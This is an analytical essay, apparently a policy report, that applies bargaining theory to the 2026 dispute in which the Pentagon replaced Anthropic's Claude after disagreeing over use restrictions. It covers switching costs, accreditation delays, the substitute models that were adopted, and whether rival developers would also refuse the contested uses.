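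Other errors make open models look worse. Researchers who want to keep their tests private often run open models through outside hosting companies, and mistakes in a host's setup can lower the scores. Such mistakes probably don't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself and checked that it could reproduce one of the developer's published scores. AISI says its own results probably understate open models' abilities slightly, because it didn't tune the models for the tasks. A ministry with skilled engineers could do that tuning.

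Tests with a fixed number of attempts also barely reflect a model's low cost. One full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a ministry could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts could be worthwhile when a model succeeds occasionally and staff can easily recognize a success. They would help less with the hardest part of the browser test, where Kimi K3 failed on all 41 flaws.

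## How wide a gap makes the threat to switch empty

A government's threat to leave a developer is credible only if the use the developer forbids is worth more to the government than the capability it would lose plus the cost of switching. So the gap that makes the threat empty, whether measured in months or index points, varies from case to case. Most estimates from 2026 put the lag at four to eight months, which could leave the threat credible for one government office but not for another.

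### What an alternative adds to a negotiation

Economists usually start with a dispute about price. In *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, Muthoo (2000) gives the example of a woman who will sell her house for anything above £50,000 and a buyer who will pay up to £70,000. Any price in between makes both better off, by £20,000 in total, but they still have to agree on how to split that gain.

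Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed two bargainers who are equally skilled and know each other's preferences, and he counted their gains from zero, the result if they fail to agree. He then set some conditions for a reasonable agreement. For example, two people in identical positions should gain equally, and they shouldn't settle for one deal if another would suit both of them better. Nash proved that only one agreement meets all his conditions, the one that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. At a price of p thousand pounds, that product is

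(p − 50) × (70 − p)

which is largest when p is 60. The two people therefore split the £20,000 equally.

Nash's theory leaves out the haggling. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two people take turns to propose a division, and each round of delay makes the prize worth less to them. Whoever proposes offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless, so they agree at once. If a round of delay reduces the prize to a fraction a of its value for the first proposer and a fraction b for the other person, the first proposer's share is

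(1 − b) / (1 − ab)

If each round of delay reduces the prize's value by 1 per cent for both sides, they split it almost equally. If the reduction is 2 per cent for a ministry and 1 per cent for a developer, and the developer proposes first, the developer gets about two-thirds.

Now suppose a second buyer makes the woman a fixed offer of £59,000. An older method treats this offer as her new starting point, which leaves £11,000 to share and raises the price to £64,500. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, compared that method with an analysis of how the bargainers would behave. They concluded that an outside option makes no difference unless the bargainer would really take it, which economists call the outside-option principle. The woman was already going to get £60,000, so her threat to sell for £59,000 is empty. An offer of £65,000 would make her threat credible,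 but the first buyer would only have to beat it by a penny.

In their experiment, the principle predicted the results better than the older method did. But *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Munighan, 1993) varied outside options, the cost of delay, the chance that the talks would end and who moved first, and found results that largely refuted the theory's predictions. People without an outside option demanded more than they should have, and many of the outcomes were wasteful. Behaviour still tended to change in the predicted direction when the conditions changed. The theory is therefore probably better for identifying which of two ministries has the stronger bargaining position than for predicting the deal either will get.

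The same reasoning applies to a choice between two partners. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller who can sell a house to one of two buyers. The outside option principle predicts that patient bargainers will agree on a price of either half the house's value to the buyer who values it more or its full value to the other buyer, whichever is higher.

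If the roles are reversed, the seller is a ministry choosing between two developers. Suppose a deal with the better developer would create gains of $8 million a month to share. If a deal with the other developer would create only $3 million, the ministry gets $4 million from the better one, the same as it would with no alternative. If the second deal would create $7 million, the ministry gets $7 million and the better developer keeps $1 million, the value of its lead. Abreu and Manea also find that perfectly rational bargainers could reach many other outcomes, some after a costly delay, unless further assumptions rule these out.

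### The largest gap a government can tolerate

A dispute over a use restriction is not mainly about price, but the outside-option principle still applies. Five quantities decide whether the ministry would gain by leaving:

- F is the monthly value to the ministry of the developer's model with no restrictions.
- r is the monthly value that the restriction takes away.
- S is the monthly value of the substitute, which has no such restriction.
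- K is the switching cost.
- T is the number of months for which the ministry expects to use the substitute.

If the two models cost the same to use, staying is worth F − r a month. Leaving is worth S a month, less the switching cost spread over the months of use, or S − K/T. Leaving is better when

F − S < r − K/T

The left side is the capability gap, measured in money, and the right side is the largest gap the ministry can tolerate. This rule is an illustration rather than a result from the bargaining literature, and the numbers that follow are invented.

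Suppose the developer's model would be worth $10 million a month without restrictions, and the restriction reduces that by $1 million. Switching costs $12 million, or $0.5 million a month over the 24 months the ministry expects to use the substitute. That leaves a largest tolerable gap of $0.5 million a month, so the threat to switch is empty unless the substitute delivers more than 95 per cent of the unrestricted model's value.

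The next table shows the share of that value the substitute must exceed under other restrictions and switching costs. A figure above 100 per cent means the substitute must be better than the model it replaces.

| Monthly loss from the restriction | No switching cost | $12 million switching cost | $24 million switching cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 105% | 110% |
| $0.5 million | 95% | 100% | 105% |
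| $1 million | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| $2 million | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| $4 million | 60% | 65% | 70% |

In most of these cases, the substitute has to be so good because the ministry already gets most of what it wants. In the price example, the ministry would otherwise have received half the value of the first deal, so the second deal started to matter once it was worth more than that. A ministry under a light restriction already gets 90 per cent of the model's value, so a substitute has to provide more than that after subtracting the cost of switching.

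A developer that wants to keep a restriction therefore has good reason to keep it narrow. Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions before the February 2026 confrontation. Whatever its motives, each concession reduced what the Pentagon could gain by switching.

If the ministry plans over 12 months instead of 24, a $12 million switching cost comes to $1 million a month, which cancels the whole benefit of escaping the restriction. But the ministry may have to spend part of that $12 million even if it stays, because customers have to adapt to a new model about once a year anyway. If that part is $8 million, leaving costs only $4 million extra, and the largest tolerable gap over 24 months rises from $0.5 million to about $0.83 million a month.

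The gap can also change during those months, so the ministry should use its average. A substitute that is $1.5 million a month behind for six months and then draws level is only $0.375 million a month behind on average over two years. The ministry could afford to leave, even though the initial gap is three times what it could tolerate permanently. If nobody improves a downloaded model, its gap may start within the limit and later exceed it.

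Even a credible threat to leave may not persuade the developer to allow the forbidden use. Suppose the gap is $200,000 a month, so the ministry would be $300,000 a month better off if it left. The developer could keep its restriction and cut the price by slightly more than $300,000 a month. A ministry that cared only about value for money would accept the discount and stay.

### When the government does not want the forbidden uses

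A ministry may object to a restriction on surveillance without planning any surveillance. In that case r is close to zero, and the top row of the table applies. With a $12 million switching cost, the substitute has to be worth 105 per cent of the developer's model. Switching to a slightly worse model would cost the ministry money every month, and the ministry would gain only the freedom to do surveillance it doesn't plan to do.

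The ministry can still have a reason to leave if it values control. It may not want to ask a company's permission in a future crisis, or to argue then about whether an old prohibition covers a new use. It may also worry about precedent. Suppose giving way to one developer would lead four other suppliers to insist on their own restrictions, costing the ministry $250,000 a month per supplier. Avoiding those restrictions is worth $1 million a month, so the ministry can tolerate a gap of up to $0.5 million, the same as if it had wanted the forbidden use.

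The developer can't easily check such a claim. Muthoo describes a similar difficulty in selling a house. A seller who knows her house is excellent can't prove it by saying so, because the owner of a bad house would say the same. Likewise, a ministry that cares little about control has reason to say it cares a great deal. Muthoo's answer is that a party can make its claim credible by accepting a costly delay, such as a strike. If a ministry puts up with months of worse service over a use it never planned, other suppliers will find its concern for control easier to believe.

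Public statements can also make a threat more credible by making it harder to withdraw. Muthoo takes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which union leaders persuade their members that a $2 wage is within reach. The leaders could then lose their jobs if they settled for much less, and an employer who knows this may pay the $2. A minister who sets a public deadline also stands to lose something by backing down. If he values that loss at $24 million, it is equivalent to another $1 million a month over two years, and the largest tolerable gap in the main example rises from $0.5 million to $1.5 million.

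The developer can use the same tactic. In February 2026, Amodei publicly refused to comply with Hegseth's deadline. When two sides commit to incompatible demands, Muthoo expects the side that would lose less by backing down to give way. If both would lose a lot by backing down, they will probably fail to agree, even when a deal would have left both better off.

### How a lag becomes a loss

The gap between models is measured in months or index points, but the ministry's decision depends on value, and how the gap translates into value depends on the work. Suppose the substitute is six months behind the developer's model, and three offices that each get $10 million of value a month from the developer's model are considering a switch.

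The first office summarises long documents. Its staff need summaries accurate enough to rely on, and models passed that level some time ago. The better model writes slightly better summaries, but staff do nothing differently as a result, so the office loses nothing by switching to the substitute. If the substitute fell below that level, the office would lose almost all the benefit of using a model, because staff would have to check every summary against the original. The gap between the two models is therefore harmless only while the substitute is accurate enough, and the accuracy required can rise as people give the model harder documents.

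The second office writes software, where each improvement in the model adds value. Suppose a typical job takes 20 steps and the model must get them all right. The developer's model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, so it finishes about 82 per cent of jobs. The substitute gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and finishes about 67 per cent. If value is proportional to the number of finished jobs, this difference of one percentage point per step costs the office 18 per cent of the value, or $1.8 million a month. Engineers could reduce the loss by repairing some of the failed jobs, but their time also costs money.

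The third office defends a network against a foreign intelligence service, so the value of its model depends on which model the attacker has. Suppose defence is worth $10 million a month when the office's model is at least as good as the attacker's, and $2 million when it is worse. The attacker is four months behind the frontier. The developer's model keeps the office four months ahead of the attacker, but the substitute would put it two months behind.

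| Office | Value with the developer's model | Value with a substitute six months behind | Gap | Leaving, if the largest tolerable gap is $0.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | $10 million | $10 million | None | Pays |
| Software | $10 million | $8.2 million | $1.8 million | Does not pay |
| Network defence | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million | Does not pay |

The six-month lag is harmless in the first office but decisive in the third. The network office could justify leaving only if the restriction cost it more than $8.5 million a month. Its position also depends on how far the attacker is behind the frontier, which neither the ministry nor the developer controls. If the attacker were ten months behind, the substitute would still be ahead, and the gap would fall to zero. The change is more gradual in real contests, because a slightly worse model still finds most of the same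 flaws.

An average score on many tests hides these differences, so a government deciding whether it can leave a developer would learn more by testing a substitute on the work of its most demanding offices. The NSA reportedly used Mythos after the ban on Anthropic, which suggests that one demanding office can keep a government buying from a developer it has otherwise dropped.

A ministry can also let its offices choose separately. The summaries office switches to the open-weight model, while the network office keeps the developer's model and accepts the developer's terms. The ministry gives up less this way than by moving every office, but its threat is weaker because the developer loses only some revenue and keeps its restriction in the office that most needs its model.

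### Only the best alternative counts

A ministry with several substitutes will threaten to switch to whichever is best after accounting for switching costs. The others add nothing to the threat while that one is available.

Suppose the restriction now costs the ministry $3 million a month. An unrestricted rival closed model would be worth $9.7 million a month, and an unrestricted open-weight model $8.5 million. Moving to either costs $0.5 million a month, as before.

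| The ministry's choice | Monthly value after switching costs |
|---|---|
| Stay and accept the restriction | $7 million |
| Move to the rival, which allows the use | $9.2 million |
| Move to the rival, which imposes the same restriction | $6.2 million |
| Move to the open-weight model | $8 million |

While the rival allows the use, the ministry can threaten to switch to the rival. The open-weight model would still be a worse alternative than the rival even if it were worth $1 million a month more to the ministry. If the rival adopts the same restriction, switching to it becomes worse than staying, and only the open-weight model keeps the ministry's threat credible. Open-weight models therefore matter most when all the closed developers refuse to allow the use.

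In this example, the open model has to be worth more than $7.5 million a month to the ministry, or the ministry will stay with its present developer whatever that developer forbids. The Pentagon can't use the Chinese models that come closest to the frontier, so its threat to switch is closer to being empty than that of a government that can use them.

An open-weight model can also help a ministry that keeps using the developer's model. In the first example, the developer's model was worth $9 million a month with the restriction and $10 million without it. The ministry could keep that model for permitted work and install an open-weight model only for the forbidden use. Suppose the open-weight model does that job four-fifths as well, making it worth $0.8 million a month, and the small installation costs $4.8 million, or $0.2 million a month over two years. The two models are then worth $9.6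 million a month to the ministry after the installation cost. The restriction costs it $0.4 million a month instead of $1 million, and the developer loses no sales.

Under these assumptions, leaving the developer altogether would make sense only if the substitute were better than the developer's model. The ministry has less need to threaten to leave, because it can get around most of the restriction by using the substitute only for the forbidden work. This works when the forbidden use is a separate job, such as searching a database of citizens' records, but works badly when it is one step in a larger task. A ministry that wanted a single system to plan an operation and choose its targets would have trouble handing only the targeting to another model.

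A weak model may also be useful during the dispute. Besides its outside option, a party has an inside option, which is what it gets while the dispute continues. The woman selling her house can go on living in it, and the more she enjoys that, the less she needs to sell. Muthoo gives the example of Margaret Thatcher's government, which had the Coal Board build up a year's stock of coal before it took on the miners' union. The stock couldn't replace the miners permanently, but it made a long strike much easier to bear.

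Suppose a developer's model is worth $10 million a month to a ministry and costs the developer $2 million a month to supply. The price divides the remaining $8 million between them, and if they are equally patient, each gets $4 million. An open model worth $3 million a month makes no difference as a permanent replacement, because the ministry would get more from a deal. But if the ministry can run the open model during the talks, while its usual service is suspended, it already has $3 million a month and an agreement adds only $5 million. The ministry then gets its $3 million plus half of the $5 million, or $5.5 million a month, which is $1.5 million more than before because it loses less by waiting.

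The Pentagon didn't need an open-weight model in reserve in early 2026, because Anthropic couldn't switch off the copy of Claude the Pentagon was already using. A ministry that uses a model through the developer's own service could lose access on the first day of a dispute, so it has more reason to keep an open-weight model ready, even one it would never choose permanently.

### Paying to keep a second supplier

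Defence ministries had this problem long before AI. A company that develops a new missile may be the only one that can make it, which gives it bargaining power over the next order. One remedy is second sourcing, in which the ministry pays another company to learn to make the same missile.

*Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) models a government that buys a new weapon in two stages. The developer makes the first batch, and a second company then bids against it for the rest. The government can also buy a different system instead. Only the developer knows its own costs, so it has an incentive to exaggerate them. Under the contracts that cost the government least, a developer that reports high costs loses the remaining work, and the government buys the different system even though it costs even more. The government accepts the extra expense so that the developer has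 less to gain by exaggerating.

An AI developer could similarly exaggerate how many staff it would lose, or how much its reputation would suffer, if it lifted a restriction. By Anton and Yao's reasoning, a government that never accepts the inferior alternative gives the developer little reason to be honest about these harms.

The Institute for Defense Analyses found very few cases in about 25 years in which the Pentagon held a formal competition between two distinctly different weapons that could serve as near-substitutes. Weapons more often compete through the budget. When one becomes too expensive, the armed service buying it may order fewer and buy more of another. An agency that pays for AI by usage could apply the same pressure by moving a little more of its work to a rival each month, without announcing a break.

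Some evidence suggests that adding a second supplier can lower prices. *The effects of competition on defense contractor pricing behavior* (1988) examined five subsystems of the Sidewinder air-to-air missile that each had two suppliers. The original suppliers cut their prices more after the second entered, and the new suppliers were competitive on price immediately. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions*, a theoretical analysis of the Pentagon's practice of splitting orders between contractors, found that it lowers expected costs only in some cases. Entry is expensive, and each supplier gets less practice when it makes only part of the order.

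The buyer can also act as the second supplier. Beladi and Mukherjee (2008), in *Strategic bi-sourcing*, show that a company may gain by making some of a component itself, even when an outside supplier makes it more cheaply, because the supplier then charges less. Similarly, a ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own machines may save money overall, even if each useful answer from that model costs more than one from the developer.

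With second sourcing, a ministry pays K in the threshold formula before a dispute, when it installs and accredits a second model. It can't recover that money by staying with its current developer, so K is no longer a cost of switching. In the main example, this doubles the largest tolerable gap from $0.5 million to $1 million a month.

Whether this is worth $12 million depends on how the developer responds. Suppose the actual gap is $0.8 million a month. Before the ministry pays, its threat to switch is empty. Afterwards, switching would leave it $0.2 million a month better off, or $4.8 million over two years. A discount of that size would recover less than half of what the second model cost. If the developer drops the restriction instead, the ministry gains $24 million. A second model is therefore a poor investment if it only leads to a discount in one dispute. It is easier to justify if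 the ministry expects several disputes or needs a backup for outages anyway.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2025), in *Markets, Contracts, or Firms?*, examine when a buyer should pay for several suppliers to enter a market. Having more than one supplier duplicates expensive equipment but weakens each supplier's bargaining power once the buyer depends on it. In their model, competition prevails when the costs a supplier can't recover are low, and at most one supplier remains active when they are high.

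Training a frontier model is enormously expensive, but commercial customers already pay for several developers to do it. A government only has to cover what is specific to its own work, such as security clearances, installation on classified networks and retraining for secret material. Those costs are far smaller, so a rich defence ministry could realistically keep several closed suppliers ready. Commercial customers don't reliably pay for open weights, however, so a government that wanted a strong open-weight model might have to support its training as well.

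*Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) considers customers who must spend money before they can use a new product and who fear that its only seller will charge a low price at first and a high one later. If those setup costs are large, the seller can earn more by committing in advance to let competitors in later, because customers will then take the risk of buying. An AI developer could reassure a nervous ministry in a similar way, for example by agreeing that the ministry may keep using an installed model after the contract ends. The developer would give up some power in a later dispute in return for winning the customer now.

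However, most of this research is about price. A second missile manufacturer wants the order and does not object to the missile, but a second AI developer may object to the same uses as the first.

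## What it took the Pentagon to stop using Claude

The Pentagon took about eight months to stop using Claude, from President Trump's order on 27 February 2026 to the Pentagon's announcement in October. Installing other models was the quickest part. It took longer to approve them for classified work, to rebuild what staff had made with Claude and to persuade people to stop using it.

### Where Claude was in early 2026

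In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Until shortly before the ban, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on classified networks. The military already used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on unclassified systems. But in mid-February an official said replacing Claude quickly would be hard because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

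Claude's best-known use was in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Maven combines data from many sources and picks out possible targets. It grew out of a 2017 project to label drone footage, and by 2024 it had tens of thousands of users, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to $1.3 billion.

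Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies military AI at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that Claude worked like a chatbot on top of existing software. It summarised information and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon, so the Pentagon could remove it without redesigning its weapons. But Maven also relied on prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of Maven, according to a source in CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*.

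The military was using Claude in its operations in Iran that March, so switching it off at once would have been risky. On 9 March Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg told commanders that by the end of September Maven would become a program of record, a status that brings stable long-term funding. The Pentagon was expanding Maven across the armed forces while trying to remove Claude from it.

### The first three months

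Trump's six-month phase-out gave the Pentagon until late August, but Hegseth told contractors to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic "effective immediately", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Taken literally, that would have stopped Palantir from dealing with Anthropic while Maven still used Claude. One defence official admitted that disentangling Claude would be a "huge pain", according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). Amodei promised to help with a smooth transition, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*, which made a sudden loss of support less likely.

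Three days after the ban, the Pentagon began testing which models 25 of its "power users" liked best. The tests were still going on in late May, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). Power users are sensible testers because they know what Claude did for them, but 25 people are too few to rank models of similar quality. If 15 of them preferred ChatGPT, the share of all power users who prefer it could plausibly be from 40 to 80 per cent. Users may also like a model that gives them wrong answers, so the Pentagon would have needed to test accuracy separately.

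In March, Pentagon officials gave different impressions of their progress in replacing Claude. Michael expected little disruption, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit*. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* (2026) quoted him as saying the Pentagon had "already deployed OpenAI in the last few weeks" and reported that it would add Gemini next. But Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). He also said engineers had begun work on several replacements and expected to have them ready for operations "very soon", according to Curry's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M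 Contract Dispute* (2026).

Both men could have been right, because a model can be running on a classified network while the software that officers use in an operation still sends its queries to Claude. An official can therefore say the Pentagon has "deployed" a model before that model has replaced Claude for any task.

### Why some staff waited

Many of the people who used Claude didn't want to lose it. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report of 19 March, quoted Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors who considered Claude better than its rivals. One contractor said that career IT staff hated the decision because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". An official said people were obeying because nobody wanted to end their career over it. Some of them had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel.

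A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the move away from Claude because they were still using it to create workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Some contractors were considering removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

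Waiting made sense for an office that expected a settlement. Suppose moving to another model costs $3 million and moving back costs another $2 million. If the office sees a 40 per cent chance that the government will lift the ban before the deadline, waiting saves it $2 million on average, as long as Claude keeps working and the office can still move in time. According to Virginia Business' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026), Trump said in late April that Anthropic was "shaping up", which must have encouraged offices that were waiting.

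This kind of delay weakens a government's threat to leave. A minister can announce that the department will switch, but the developer may learn from its own users that hardly anyone has started.

Most of Reuters' sources were anonymous, and people who have spent months building with a tool will probably be fond of it. Their complaints are therefore better evidence of how hard it was to switch than of whether Claude was better. One senior official who described developers' frustration at losing Claude Code also said they shouldn't have relied on a single tool.

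### What made up the switching cost

Changing the model itself was a small part of the switch. It takes minutes, according to Scientific American, and a source close to Palantir said it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones".

The replacement first needed accreditation for classified networks. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters in March that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. At that pace, certification would have finished six to twelve months after the Pentagon's phase-out ended.

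The Pentagon seems to have sharply cut the time it takes to get an AI system onto classified networks. *Pentagon Taps Seven AI Firms for Classified Networks* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that, according to people in the industry, the process used to take 18 months or more and now took less than three. If they were right, this probably strengthened the Pentagon's bargaining position more than anything else in the effort. A developer has little reason to worry about being replaced when its customer needs a year and a half to approve another supplier. The shorter process would also help the Pentagon in its next dispute. However, PYMNTS doesn't explain what changed. Officials may have removed needless delays, or they may have checked the new systems less thoroughly and so accepted more security risk.

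Some of the new models also needed Grace Blackwell chips, which the intelligence agencies were short of, so an agency could have approval to use a model but no machines to run it. The administration diverted $800 million from other purposes to get computing capacity sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). The agencies still faced a long wait, because the classified cloud has its own data centres, physically separate from commercial ones, and the new chips need liquid cooling and a lot of electricity.

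Staff and contractors then had to rebuild what they had made with Claude. Maven's workflows were the largest known example, and Reuters couldn't determine how long Palantir would need to replace them. Individual developers expected to lose agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data. While developers were rebuilding their tools, other work didn't get done.

Retraining people may have taken longest. Every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people who had used Claude for months knew which prompts it handled badly and which answers needed checking. Those who had built the most around Claude had the most to relearn. Kahn, who studies automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too much), worried that it would rise at first because staff would be watching for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. For example, an intelligence analyst who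 had learned that Claude muddled dates might check every date in a summary and miss an invented place name.

These accounts suggest that time limited the Pentagon more than money did, because it could pay for engineers and chips but could not quickly get approvals, finished data centres or experienced users. They don't give a total cost for the move.

### A good model on a poor system

The ban probably didn't slow down the US official who needed four hours on government systems for what took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official was describing GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, which had never included Claude. The platform offered only Google's Gemini until ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

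Both the model and the system around it were different at home. Separating their effects would require running one of the Pentagon's models at home with the same agents and email connection, a test nobody has reported running. If the job then took 30 minutes, Claude's quality would account for 10 of the 220 lost minutes and the government's system for the other 210. If it took two hours, Claude's quality would account for 100 minutes.

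A government that blames the model for this kind of loss may overestimate how much it depends on the model's developer. If it regained access to Claude and installed it on the same platform, most of the four hours might remain. A government could also underestimate its dependence, because software developers who lost Claude Code lost the model as well as its tools.

More than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own system, in its first five months. That doesn't establish how good the system is, because some of them may have had little choice about using it. Another official told Vincent that team members must run their work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office.

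### What replaced Claude

The known replacements were all closed models.

| System | Model before the ban | Models afterwards | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Claude | ChatGPT and Grok | Michael's remarks in September |
| GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform | Gemini | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok | Pentagon announcement in August |
| StateChat, the State Department's chatbot | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | Internal State Department document |

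Google also supplied newer models to GenAI.mil during the phase-out. The Pentagon added Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash in April, according to *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026).

Before the phase-out began, sources warned that Grok might not be a like-for-like substitute, and in March a contractor told Reuters that it often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael was praising its speed. These judgments are compatible, because a fast model can be inconsistent and xAI had released a newer version in between, but none of them measures how often Grok was right.

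The Pentagon's agreements of 1 May also covered two companies with open-weight models, Nvidia and Reflection. Nvidia's agreement centres on its open Nemotron models, designed for agents that carry out multi-step tasks, according to TechSpot.

An agreement did not mean that a model was in use. Some of the eight companies were already on contract while others were still settling details, a Pentagon spokesperson said, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The announcements gave no availability date for any model. Reflection published its first model's weights on 16 October, months after Michael says Maven had moved. Nvidia's models could have arrived sooner, but Michael named only ChatGPT and Grok when he described what Maven's users had tried.

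None of these accounts describes an open-weight model doing work that Claude used to do. The Pentagon's threat to leave Anthropic therefore seems to have depended on rival developers of closed models. The open-weight agreements would be more useful as a backup if the Pentagon had already accredited a model and started using it, because most of the work of switching comes after the contract.

### A step down at the State Department

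The State Department stopped using Claude much faster than the Pentagon did, and it accepted an older model to do so. It moved StateChat from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026). Staff who had built custom assistants on Claude had until 6 March, one week after Trump's order, to switch. The Treasury and the federal housing agency also dropped Anthropic's products, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic* (2026).

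GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months before the Claude version's. A diplomat drafting a note about the Trump administration would have been using a model with no information about the outcome of the 2024 election, unless someone gave it newer documents. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* called GPT-4.1 outdated and said the switch wasn't an upgrade, "at least not yet".

The State Department switched from Claude to GPT-4.1 in about a week, although Trump had allowed some agencies six months. Either its leaders thought GPT-4.1 was good enough for office work, or they cared more about obeying promptly than about the difference in quality. A spokesperson said the department was carrying out the president's direction, so the decision was not based on how well either model summarized documents for diplomats. The switch therefore doesn't prove that staff lost little by it.

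This is the clearest case in the dispute of a government office knowingly accepting an older substitute. The department could do this partly because a chatbot for office work is easier to replace than a model inside a targeting system, where the Pentagon needed new approvals and workflows before it could switch.

### Conflicting accounts of the finish

Michael gave his fullest account to Vincent and other reporters on 10 September, two weeks after the six months had run out. He said that about 90 per cent had moved, that all of the Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of September.

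In the remarks Vincent quotes, Michael didn't say what the 90 per cent measured. If a department has moved 90 of its 100 systems but the last ten handle half of all requests, only half the work has moved. The last systems are also likely to be the hardest to move, since people usually start with the easy ones. This makes Michael's statement about Maven more important, because Maven was both large and difficult.

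The date of Maven's move is uncertain. The Star reported on 25 May that the military still relied heavily on Claude for Maven, so Michael's "months ago" probably meant sometime in the summer. But unnamed sources reportedly told the BBC that Claude was still in Maven in late September. If they were right, Michael was wrong or was using "transitioned" loosely. For example, the new models might have become the standard choice by the summer while some workflows, or some military commands, still used Claude. Michael is a named official with detailed knowledge, but he has a strong interest in reporting success. The public cannot judge how much the BBC's sources knew.

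In October the accounts agreed more closely. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said Claude had "already been replaced" at the Pentagon with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). A Pentagon spokesperson then said the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. If so, the Pentagon missed its own deadline by a month or two but finished in well under the 12 to 18 months that Saunders had expected certification alone to take.

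Sankar's claim about operational impact is harder to assess. He is well placed to know what runs inside Maven, but his company sells Maven to the Pentagon and did much of the work of replacing Claude. Michael and the spokesperson were also describing the success of their own department's decision. No one has published a comparison of how well the military did the same work before and after the change. If analysts now took 10 per cent longer to prepare a report, or missed one more intercepted message in a hundred, missions might still succeed and senior officials could sincerely report no impact. To detect such differences, the Pentagon would have to give Claude and its replacements the same past cases and have people grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

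The October statement also seems to conflict with reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos in August. The agency may have stopped by October, or the spokesperson may not have counted its use. Michael's narrower statement in November ruled out only certain uses of Claude, so it might still permit searching networks for software flaws.

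## Whether the substitutes would refuse too

The Pentagon could stop using Claude because OpenAI, Google and xAI were willing to supply their models instead. If all three had refused the uses that Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would have paid to switch and then met the same restrictions. Its only other choice would have been an American open-weight model much weaker than Claude.

A refusal stops a government only if every other developer with a good enough model also refuses, and each of them gains by agreeing when the others refuse.

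### Why a common refusal is hard to keep

Suppose two developers have equally good models, and a ministry offers a contract for a use that both would prefer nobody to supply. The contract is worth $10 million to a developer that wins all of it, or $5 million to each if they share it. If both hold to the restriction, that is worth $8 million to each. The table shows what one developer gets.

| | The other holds the restriction | The other gives way |
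|---|---|---|
| Holds the restriction | $8 million | Nothing |
| Gives way | $10 million | $5 million |

Each developer earns more by giving way, whatever the other does. It gets $10 million instead of $8 million if the other holds, and $5 million instead of nothing if the other gives way. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both give way and get $5 million each, although each would have earned $8 million if both had held.

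Giving way can also cost a developer money, because staff may resign and customers may leave. If that cost is $3 million, giving way earns $7 million when the other developer holds and $2 million when both give way. A developer now does better by holding or giving way according to which it expects the other to do.

If the cost is more than $5 million, a developer will refuse no matter what its rival does. Anthropic seems to have been in this position, since it kept refusing after xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

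The more developers there are, the less likely it is that all of them will refuse. If each of four developers has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all four refuse is 41 per cent.

### What the rivals accepted

On 23 February, four days before the government broke with Anthropic, xAI agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems for "all lawful uses". Officials didn't regard Grok as a full replacement for Claude, so the decisions of OpenAI and Google mattered more.

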